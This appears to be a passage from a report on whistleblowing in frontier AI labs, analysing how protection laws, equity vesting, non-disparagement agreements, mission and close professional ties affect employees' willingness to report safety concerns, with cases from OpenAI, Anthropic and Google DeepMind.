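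The law has even less effect if the employee doubts that it covers her. If she thinks there is an even chance that it does, her expected cost is $90,500, halfway between the two totals. If she has never heard of the law, she will decide as if it did not exist. Managers who can no longer safely dismiss her might also turn to informal retaliation. The chance of informal retaliation would have to rise from 50 to 89 percent to cancel the law's benefit entirely.

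The numbers are arbitrary, and the law would look more or less effective with different ones. An engineer with a young family might put the cost of dismissal far above $300,000, and then a good remedy would matter more to her. Many employees also do not make such calculations. Some feel obliged to report whatever the consequences, and others are too frightened to consider the odds.

### Deterring employers and approving of reporting

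The strongest argument for whistleblower protection laws is that they can prevent retaliation without an employee using them. Win rates in retaliation claims count only cases in which an employee believed that retaliation had happened. They leave out cases in which a manager wanted to dismiss a whistleblower but stopped after talking to the company's lawyers. A law that deterred all retaliation would produce no successful claims, so low win rates are weak evidence that a law has failed. Employees who see colleagues report wrongdoing and keep their jobs may also become less afraid, even if they have never heard of the law.

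*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) found in a laboratory experiment that protection led to more reports of misbehavior. But unfounded claims made prosecutors less inclined to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect on wrongdoers. If weak claims reduced the chance that a report works from 10 to 5 percent in the invented example, the engineer would have to value the correction at $1.42 million before she reported, a higher threshold than without the law. The experiment cannot show how often this happens in real agencies, which have ways to screen out weak claims.

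People may also take a law as a sign that society approves of reporting. If colleagues come to see a whistleblower as someone doing her duty rather than a troublemaker, the law could reduce even the informal retaliation that courts rarely punish. In the example, lowering the chance of informal retaliation from 50 to 30 percent would cut the expected cost from $71,000 to $51,000.

Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, told Transformer that companies often improve their internal reporting channels when a country passes whistleblower protections. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, give whistleblowers monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. If these procedures lead managers to act on more reports, the law will also have addressed the expectation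 that reports will be ignored, which protection from retaliation does not address. The rise in reporting by federal employees after the 1989 act fits this account, though the act may not have caused it.

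## How equity and secrecy agreements affect speaking up in AI labs

Researchers at frontier AI labs often receive much of their pay in shares. A researcher who loses her job for reporting wrongdoing may therefore lose far more than her wages, and a contract may forbid her to criticize the company after she leaves. But shares can also make her rich enough to leave and say what she likes. Which effect is stronger depends partly on contract terms that the labs mostly keep private.

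### How the shares and agreements work

Vesting is the schedule by which promised shares become the employee's own. Suppose a lab promises a new engineer shares worth $4 million. A quarter of them vest after one year, and the rest vest in equal monthly amounts over the next three. If she leaves after 11 months, she gets nothing. If she leaves after two years, she keeps $2 million and forfeits the rest. She usually loses the unvested shares whether she resigns or the company dismisses her.

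Employees have to sell their vested shares to turn them into cash. Shareholders in a listed company such as Alphabet, which owns Google, can sell on the stock market. Employees of an unlisted company usually need its permission to sell, and often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff. The company decides when to hold the sale, how much each person may sell and whether former employees can take part. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares, which would eventually free their staff from waiting for such sales.

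A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal the company's secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticize the company, even if her criticism reveals nothing secret. An engineer who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can call her former employer reckless in a newspaper interview. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, the company could sue her for it.

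### The argument that equity keeps people silent

The argument rests on three premises:

1. A report may lower the company's value, and the value of the employee's shares with it.
2. The company may force her out, and she would then forfeit her unvested shares.
3. She would lose more than a legal remedy would restore.

Suppose the new engineer discovers that the lab has hidden a failed safety test. All $4 million of her shares are still unvested, and reporting the test would raise her chance of losing them by 15 percentage points. Her expected loss from reporting is 15% × $4 million = $600,000. If she owned the same shares outright and could sell them, the company could not take them away by dismissing her. She would lose money only if the share price fell, and a 1 percent fall would cost her $40,000.

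| Her $4 million in shares | How a report could cost her | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested | 15-point higher chance of forfeiting them | $600,000 |
| Vested, but the company can cancel them | 15-point higher chance of cancellation | $600,000 |
| Vested, and she can sell them | 1 percent fall in the share price | $40,000 |
| Already sold | None | $0 |

The numbers are invented, but even large changes to them would leave a gap between the rows. Her report would have to cut the share price by 15 percent for her to lose as much on her vested shares as on her unvested ones.

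Only some reports are likely to lower the company's value. Investors will rarely hear of a complaint to a manager. If an employee tells a regulator or a newspaper about a failed test, the share price could fall, but some of the fall would come from the failure itself. If the result would become public within a year anyway, her silence only delays the loss, which could grow if the lab sells a dangerous product in the meantime.

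Forfeiture is the strongest part of the argument because she can lose her shares without the company proving that she did anything wrong, or even dismissing her. If colleagues shut her out until she resigns, she forfeits the same shares, so informal retaliation can cost her as much as formal retaliation. Vesting also gives her a reason to wait. After a year, $1 million of her shares will have vested, and the expected loss from reporting will have fallen by $150,000. But if the lab grants her new shares every year, the amount at risk may never shrink.

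Employees usually can't count on legal remedies to make up for retaliation, because few retaliation claims succeed and cases can take years. An employee who stood to lose $600,000 and had a 30 percent chance of recovering all of it would still have an expected loss of $420,000.

### Stock options and whistleblowing at public companies

The best-known evidence comes from companies that shareholders accused of misreporting their finances. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined the stock options these companies gave ordinary employees. An option lets its holder buy a share later at a fixed price. It pays off only if the market price rises above that price, so employees with options gain when false accounts push the share price up.

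The researchers collected 784 shareholder class actions against 663 companies, covering 1996 to 2011. The alleged violations spanned 1,243 company-years (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016). They compared these companies with every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation. Posner (2016), writing for the law firm Cooley, gives the main averages.

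| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a share of all company shares |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, from the start of the violation until its discovery | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after the violation became public | 1.67% |
| Companies not accused | 1.62% |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, during the violation | 1.37% |
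| Accused companies without a whistleblower, during the violation | 2.44% |

Companies without a whistleblower granted 78 percent more options than companies with one. Their employees also held more options in total, worth 6.14 percent of the company's shares compared with 3.47 percent. Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by granting options that give employees a reason to keep quiet.

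*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* calls its evidence "circumstantial", because the researchers could not observe why any employee did or did not report. In a published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan (2016) agreed that the evidence was largely circumstantial and found it puzzling in several respects. He called for more research to rule out other explanations.

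The two groups of companies may have differed in size. Large companies tend to grant a smaller percentage of their shares to staff and have more employees who might blow the whistle, which could produce a gap in the averages even if options had no effect on anyone. The averages imply that accused companies granted about 54 percent more options than the others, but Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, puts the difference at 14 percent, presumably after adjusting for differences between the companies.

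Options may also lead to misconduct instead of covering it up. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when ordinary employees received more options, companies did more to inflate their reported profits, through business decisions more than through accounting entries. Those decisions could include postponing useful spending. If employees with options help to inflate profits, accused companies will have granted more options even if no manager thought about whistleblowers. Some of those employees would then have a further reason to keep quiet, since a report would expose their own part in the misconduct.

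The comparison also depends on fewer than 70 companies, because only about 10 percent of those in the data had a whistleblower. It counts only employees who went to regulators or the press, so it misses anyone who complained to a manager and got nowhere. As Morris points out, all the companies had been caught, so the data may leave out any company that silenced its staff completely. Leaving those out would make the effect of options look smaller than it is, while a difference in company size would make it look larger.

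The study applies only partly to AI labs. In an accounting fraud, the share price depends on the lie, so every employee with options gains as long as the fraud continues. Hiding a safety test may hardly affect a lab's value, so an employee's main worry would be forfeiting their equity.

### Experiments on vesting

Call and colleagues had no data on when the options vested. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson studied the timing of vesting in an experiment on 211 people, described in their working paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*. They varied whether a person's options would vest soon or much later, and whether the stock's market price was above the strike price, which makes options valuable, or below it.

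Equity did not simply discourage people from reporting a fraud. People with valuable options were less willing to report than people with worthless options when the options would vest much later, but more willing when the options were about to vest.

Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something to lose want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. They also found a less flattering explanation. Half of the participants who held stock options said they would sell their stock if they could after discovering a fraud. Selling on inside knowledge is illegal, but someone who planned to do it could report the fraud afterwards without losing money on the stock. Staff at an unlisted lab could not sell until the next tender offer.

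According to the same paper, *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) found that people with unrestricted stock were less willing to blow the whistle than people with restricted stock, which the holder cannot yet sell. This seems to contradict the engineer's calculation, in which unvested shares give her more reason to stay silent than shares she can sell. But restricted stock can also give her a reason to speak up, because she cannot sell it before a scandal and so benefits if the company fixes its problems early. That reason may matter more to an employee who trusts her managers, while the risk of losing the stock if the company forces her out may matter more to one who expects retaliation.

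These experiments measured only what people said they would do about an imaginary fraud.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that forbade them from ever criticizing the company or mentioning the ban. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as its models became more powerful. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

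Vox, a news website, described the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. The change let Kokotajlo keep the money he had been ready to lose. He and 12 other current and former lab employees later signed an open letter about such agreements.

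The threat to take back equity may have had an effect even though OpenAI said it had never taken any back, because the company would not need to carry out the threat if everyone signed. People who signed could not say so without breaking the agreement, so it is hard to know how many kept quiet because of it. The public learned about the terms partly because one person was willing to risk most of his family's wealth.

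The episode also shows why the distinction between vested and unvested shares can mislead. In the engineer's case, a power to cancel vested shares raises the expected loss from $40,000 to $600,000. Vox reported that OpenAI's documents also allowed it to exclude former employees from share sales. At an unlisted company, that could prevent a critic from selling her shares for years.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

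Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that employees had to stay six months before any equity vested, so Coxon left two months too early to receive any. He still held equity in OpenAI, where he had previously worked.

Coxon announced his resignation on X. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. According to Fortune, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

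Coxon could have removed the risk of forfeiting his first shares by staying silent for two more months. Such a short wait gives an employee a strong reason to postpone a warning but little reason to abandon it. He left anyway, so unvested equity does not silence everyone, but his case is little evidence of how many others decide to wait.

His OpenAI equity could have made speaking up easier or harder. It may have helped him afford to be unemployed, though he did not say how much he held. It also gave him a financial reason not to criticize OpenAI, since a warning that frightened investors or legislators could reduce the equity's value. He criticized the company anyway, perhaps because the expected loss seemed small to him, as a slight fall in the share price does in the engineer's example.

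Giving up equity can also make a warning more believable. Some skeptics think AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A researcher who gives the same warning while holding millions of dollars in Anthropic shares is easier to accuse of marketing.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he did not report specific wrongdoing at Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure to race would do in the future. His case is therefore better evidence about how free employees are to criticize a lab than about how they decide whether to expose a hidden safety test. Exposing a test would reveal confidential information and might lead to a lawsuit.

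### The dispute at Google DeepMind

The dispute at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in November 2026 was about a ban on criticism and the fear of a lawsuit. It began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who objected to Google's military work. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she first tried to change the company from inside. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud services to Israel. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

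Liguori asked to discuss the contract in a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. By her account, Google deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues also petitioned Google's chief executive against a partnership with the Pentagon, which Google later signed in April 2026. She resigned on October 20 and spoke to the press, although her contract barred her from ever criticizing Google. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired, but that "being sued by Google is different".

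Her departure led other British staff to check their contracts. The Washington Post reported the dispute on November 3 after examining a contract in which the ban had no end date. According to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of that report, two current employees told the newspaper that the terms made it harder to inform the public about the possible consequences of AI. Both spoke anonymously because they feared the company's reaction. Dozens of staff discussed the contracts on an internal platform, some using emoji that alluded to George Orwell's *1984*.

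Google replied that it did not enforce the criticism ban against former employees, and an executive told UK staff the same. It had also removed the post-departure ban from contracts for new hires. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". The company also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

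Google left existing contracts unchanged, though staff wanted it to change those too. One employee argued that if the ban was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google's assurance that it never intends to use the ban should reduce that fear, since a court might hold the company to a public promise. But an employee who relies on that promise must trust future managers to keep it, or pay a lawyer to find out whether they have to. Google would lose little by deleting the ban if it really never intends to use it.

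British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, even after they leave, but it does not protect every public criticism, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). An engineer who discloses a crime may be protected whatever her contract says, but she may not be if she publicly criticizes a lawful military contract because she thinks it is immoral.

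OpenAI asked employees to agree to silence when they left, by which time they knew what they might want to say. At Google, many DeepMind staff accepted their clause as a condition of employment, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. New recruits have little reason to contest a clause that restricts warnings they do not yet expect to give, and by the time they want to give one, they have already signed. Liguori, for example, had not heard of Project Nimbus when she joined.

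Lifting the ban on criticism by former employees also does little to protect people who want to stay. The two employees who spoke anonymously still worked at Google, and their managers could punish them in ways unrelated to that clause.

### Wealth as a source of independence

Equity can also make speaking up easier. An engineer who has sold $4 million of shares can live for years without a salary, pay a lawyer and turn down an exit payment that requires her silence. If other labs want to hire her, dismissal may cost her little more than a few months' pay and her unvested shares, some of which a new employer might replace. Coxon moved between two of the leading labs within three years, which suggests that a researcher with his skills had a choice of employers.

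Public resignations give this argument some support. Mills notes that other AI researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. But the same pattern would appear if equity kept people quiet until it vested. Public resignations also leave out wealthy employees who stayed quiet.

Some employees depend on their employer more than others. A well-known researcher who joined early may have sold millions of dollars in shares, while a recent recruit may have a large unvested grant and little money saved. Contractors and administrative staff can also see wrongdoing, but they may have little equity and fewer rival offers. Even a researcher with many offers may find fewer of them after a public dispute, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and some may hesitate to hire a critic.

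Wealth makes it easier for employees to leave a lab, but people who can leave easily may do so without reporting wrongdoing. In Hirschman's terms, they choose exit without using voice. An engineer who disapproves of a hidden safety test could retire, start her own company or join a rival, and tell nobody. After leaving, she can no longer see whether the lab has corrected the problem, and her confidentiality agreement still covers the details that would make a report useful to a regulator.

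### Which terms matter most

A lab's power over vested shares probably does the most to discourage employees from speaking up. If the lab can cancel those shares or exclude former employees from share sales, even long-serving staff with large holdings still depend on its goodwill. If it can't, unvested shares become the main financial reason to stay silent. Frequent vesting in small amounts gives employees less reason to wait for any particular date before speaking up, but their remaining unvested shares are still at risk.

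The effect of a secrecy agreement depends on how long its ban on criticism lasts, whether it clearly exempts reports of danger, and what the employee loses by refusing to sign. She can turn down an extra payment offered for signing, but if she must sign to keep shares she has already earned, she can stay free to speak only by giving them up.

Outsiders know little about the current terms. OpenAI's 2024 promises covered the cancellation of vested equity, but it is still unclear how each lab defines misconduct that could cost an employee her shares, or who decides whether she committed it. Google has not disclosed how many DeepMind staff still have the lifelong clause. It is also unclear how much equity Anthropic and OpenAI employees have been able to sell, so outsiders cannot tell how many are in the same position as the engineer with $4 million at risk and how many could already afford to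 leave.

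## How mission and close ties affect speaking up in AI labs

Many people join frontier AI labs because they think advanced AI could do great good or great harm and want careful people to build it. Curi (2026) writes in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that several of the labs started as idealistic research groups whose scientists prized openness and collaboration. The field is also small, and people move between companies and safety organizations and may work with the same colleagues several times.

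A shared mission and close ties could keep employees silent, because a report might help a less careful rival and hurt friends who may one day be hiring. The mission could also lead employees to speak up, because people who joined a lab to prevent harm will judge the lab by whether it prevents harm.

### Why a mission might keep people silent

Suppose an engineer discovers that her lab has hidden a failed safety test, and she believes that its main rival is more reckless. If she tells a regulator, her lab may have to delay its next model, and the rival may take the lead. She could decide that the world is safer if she says nothing.

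Whether she is right depends on how much the report would slow her lab down. Suppose her lab and a rival are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful system, and she puts the risk of catastrophe at 6 percent if her lab is first and 10 percent if the rival is.

1. If she stays silent, the total risk is 50% × 6% + 50% × 10% = 8%.
2. If she reports the test, her lab has to fix the problem, which lowers the risk to 4 percent if it wins. But the delay also lowers its chance of winning from 50 percent to some smaller number, *p*.
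3. The total risk is then *p* × 4% + (1 − *p*) × 10%, which equals 10% − 6% × *p*.
4. This is below 8 percent whenever *p* is more than one-third.

By her own figures, she should report the test unless reporting it would cut her lab's chance of winning from 50 percent to below 33 percent. A few weeks' delay would probably not do that. The case for silence is stronger if she thinks the rival is worse. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if the rival wins, she should stay silent if reporting would cut her lab's chance to below 44 percent.

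Nobody can estimate such risks reliably. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. The figure was 10 percent when the question specified humans losing control of AI. Because the answer can double with the wording of the question, a difference of a few percentage points between two labs means little.

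The argument for silence also depends on her lab being the more careful one, and the hidden test is evidence against that. If she concludes that her lab is as dangerous as its rival, she no longer has a reason to protect its lead. But someone who has spent years at a lab because she believed it was the responsible one may be slow to change her mind.

Employees' fear of helping a rival lab applies mainly to external reports. If an employee tells the lab's head of safety about a problem with a test, the lab might lose a few days repeating it, but no competitor would hear of the problem.

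Close ties also give an employee reasons to stay silent. The person she would report may be a friend, and former colleagues may work at the companies where she would look for her next job. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, guesses that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people worldwide will be in a position to spot the most serious dangers over the next few years. In the podcast's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, he expects only a few dozen of them ever to seriously consider raising the alarm. In a field that small, a hiring manager can easily find someone who remembers the dispute.

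### Why it might make them speak

An employee can be committed to preventing harm without being committed to her employer. If the engineer took the job to make AI safe, a hidden safety test undermines her reason for working there, and she cares more about the danger than about her lab's reputation. This fits the 2010 survey of federal employees, in which witnesses with more concern for others were more likely to have reported wrongdoing.

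Friends can also help a person decide to speak. Labenz took part in OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 before its release. By his own account, he thought the testing project was too small and OpenAI's safety measures did not work, so he asked friends in the AI safety community what to do. He said he then took his concerns to OpenAI's board, and the company dismissed him from the project. His friends outside the company could discuss the problem without risking their own jobs, which colleagues inside a company may not be able to do.

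If commitment to the mission discourages reporting, the most committed employees should report least, especially to outsiders and when a rival lab is close behind. If it encourages reporting, they should report most. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions inside an AI lab.

### Doctors, engineers and other whistleblowers

Doctors also have a strong shared purpose and depend on the colleagues they might have to report. Catherine DesRoches and colleagues surveyed 1,891 US physicians in 2009 and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2010. Seventeen percent personally knew of a colleague who was incompetent to practice medicine. Of those, 67 percent had reported the colleague to the relevant authority.

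A third of the physicians who knew of an incompetent colleague had not reported him or her, even though medical ethics requires doctors to do so and an incompetent surgeon is more dangerous than most of the misconduct that office workers see. AI researchers have no comparable professional duty. The physicians' reporting rate was slightly higher than the 64 percent that the Ethics & Compliance Initiative found among US employees in general, but the two surveys asked about different things.

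Physicians who did nothing most often said that someone else was taking care of the problem. The next most common reasons were the belief that nothing would happen, then fear of retribution. People in ordinary workplaces give the same reasons. The physicians were describing their own conduct, so the true reporting rate may be lower.

Rocha, who never sent his e-mail about the space shuttle Columbia, also worked for an organization with a powerful mission, NASA. All seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke apart on its way home. Judging by his draft, he almost certainly cared about their safety, but caring about the mission was not enough to make him send it. A single case cannot show whether NASA's mission made him more or less likely to speak up.

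In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers from 15 industries in cases dating from 1978 to 2020 and found moral motives in at least 87 percent of them. This is only weak evidence that a sense of purpose leads people to speak up, because all 30 whistleblowers had spoken up. If moral motives were just as common among employees who saw the same wrongdoing and said nothing, they would not explain who reports. Whistleblowers also have reason to describe their motives as moral, since opponents often accuse them of acting out of resentment or greed.

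### Interviews and surveys of AI workers

Most of the direct evidence from AI labs comes from people who campaign for whistleblowers, and none of it is strong. Karl Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has interviewed current and former lab employees. One expected subtle, indirect consequences for using an official channel, rather than dismissal. This matches the experience of employees elsewhere, who mostly describe informal retaliation.

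Another told AIWI that they knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Asking how to report a problem reveals that an employee may have one to report, so a lab that explains its procedures only on request may discourage reporting. These interviews show that such worries exist, but not how common they are, because AIWI chose which remarks to publish.

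AIWI also surveyed insiders at frontier labs, and Labenz summarized some of the answers in 2025:

- Most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy.
- About half were not confident that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern.
- None was confident that regulators would understand their concerns.
- More than 90 percent could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers.

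If these answers are typical, many lab employees would not meet several of the conditions for reporting, even without the influence of loyalty or mission. But Labenz, who has donated to AIWI and volunteered for it, did not say how many people answered. The unanimous answer about regulators suggests a small or like-minded group. If 80 percent of all lab employees doubted regulators, everyone in a random sample of ten would express doubt in about one survey in nine, but everyone in a random sample of a hundred would almost never do so. The answers also predate California's SB 53 taking effect, and the notices to staff it requires may since have made company channels better known.

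A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, may provide better evidence. The university's ethics board approved the questions, which cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI has promised a report but, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have published any results.

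AIWI's survey compromises between protecting respondents and checking who they are. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To catch impostors, AIWI recruits through particular routes, includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and removes responses that contradict themselves. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Cautious employees who notice this may not take part. Many participants will probably be people who already know and trust AIWI, so the results may not represent lab employees as a whole.

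A survey by Movchan, a marketing agency, found a much larger number. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 percent of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

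The fear of blacklisting is unsurprising in a small field where colleagues become future employers. But it is unclear how many people Movchan surveyed, how they were recruited, or whether any of them worked at a frontier lab. "AI workers" could include people who add chatbots to shopping websites. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so an employee who didn't mention that a demonstration looked too good would count as staying silent.

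Even if the 82 percent figure is accurate, it does not show that AI workers are unusually silent. Milliken and colleagues interviewed employees in ordinary industries and found that 85 percent had withheld a concern at least once. A reporting rate would be more informative, but Movchan's figures do not include one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach in July. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to investigate the breach independently.

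OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its rules (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company added that its work required a high degree of trust.

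The three dismissed OpenAI employees published a four-page letter on October 8. They denied having improper contact with METR or leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and that the way people inside and outside the company were talking about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

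OpenAI has not published the specific reasons for any of the dismissals. The researchers have given their own versions, some of which appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article that Koch wrote with two other critics of OpenAI.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
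| Wang | She had opened an executive's e-mail | She opened it by accident, using access that she had asked the IT staff to remove, and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |

According to reports later in the month, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company reportedly found that they had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

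Disappearing messages are consistent with both accounts, since someone leaking secrets would use them and so would a privacy-conscious researcher talking to a friend. Because the messages are gone, OpenAI may be unable to prove a leak and the researchers may be unable to disprove one. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, since a rival or a hostile government could exploit details about its models.

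OpenAI may also sincerely believe that it was enforcing a rule about information, while the three employees believe just as sincerely that their jobs required the conversations it objects to. It would help to know what the three shared, whether OpenAI had told them what the limits were, and how it had treated employees outside the safety team who broke the same rules. If it had only warned a salesperson for using disappearing messages with a customer, dismissing a safety researcher for the same thing would look much more like retaliation.

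The dispute shows that close ties can both encourage a researcher to speak and put her at risk. Safety researchers at different organizations study many of the same dangers, so an outside friend may be the best person to ask whether a worrying result is serious. If a lab treats those friendships as a security risk, its employees may stop asking. They would then have to rely on colleagues who work for the same managers.

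The dismissal of three safety researchers may frighten their colleagues even if OpenAI's account is accurate, as Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal in January may have. OpenAI has not said publicly which acts led to the dismissals, so an employee who wants to be safe might avoid everything the three are known to have done, including talking to auditors and pressing for better monitoring. A more specific explanation would have made it easier to avoid the violation and still raise concerns, but it could also have exposed confidential information or further damaged the researchers' reputations.

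The evidence that OpenAI's employees have become more afraid is limited. It comes from three people who had just lost their jobs and wanted to defend their reputations, although they knew their former colleagues well. One way to check would be to compare the number of safety concerns employees raised internally in the months before and after the dismissals, and make the same comparison at another lab. OpenAI has not released such figures.

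Whistleblower law might not help the three much, because statutes such as Michigan's protect reports to public bodies, and METR and Redwood Research are private organizations.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, responded on October 29 by asking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the three people OpenAI dismissed had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. Specific answers could settle much of the dispute, but the signers are in the minority party and cannot force OpenAI to answer.

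In the same letter, the lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, colleagues who heard about the exchange and later saw the breach had reason to think that internal warnings change nothing, on top of any fear that the dismissals caused.

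### Open letters and activism

Many other AI employees have criticized their industry openly. As early as March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concern about safety among workers at some of the leading companies.

Three months later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They also wrote that "[o]rdinary whistleblower protections are insufficient", because many of the risks they feared did not involve illegal activity (quoted in Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

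AIWI lists seven people who signed the letter by name, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, was then working at one of the companies it criticized. Another six people signed anonymously. So most of the current employees who signed were unwilling to be identified, even on a letter about general principles.

Far more people were willing to sign a letter by July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies backed "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. By September, according to Fortune, it had more than 1,300 signatories across the frontier labs, including senior researchers.

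This growth does not necessarily mean employees had become less afraid. "A Right to Warn" accused AI companies of silencing their staff, while "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to act. The second letter also came after two more years of rapid progress, in the same month as the Hugging Face breach, so more people may have been worried.

Some researchers have gone beyond signing letters. Curi describes a small group of elite scientists who challenge executives, criticize company strategy online and influence policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees say they helped persuade OpenAI to work more closely with state legislators, and the company has since supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the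 company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Several also publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's warnings after he resigned.

These examples support the view that a mission makes people speak up, because the employees were holding their companies to the aims that had attracted them. But these employees also had unusual power. The best researchers are so scarce that competing labs have offered some of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies let them post freely on social media. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep these researchers. A mission may give many employees a reason to object, but only the most sought-after can do so without much risk.

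It is also hard to tell how much the activism achieved. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions depend on how quickly its technology is advancing. Executives also faced a political backlash against AI, which could have led them to accept regulation without pressure from researchers.

### Signing a letter and reporting misconduct

A researcher who signs a policy letter takes a different kind of risk from one who reports a hidden safety test.

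| | Signing "Pacing the Frontier" | Reporting a hidden safety test |
|---|---|---|
| What she reveals | Her opinion about policy | Facts that her employer wants to keep secret |
| Whom she accuses | No particular person | Her own managers or colleagues |
| What she has to prove | Nothing | That the test failed and someone hid it |
| Who shares the risk | More than 1,000 other signatories | Often nobody |
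| Effect on rival labs | They would have to slow down too | They may gain ground on her lab |

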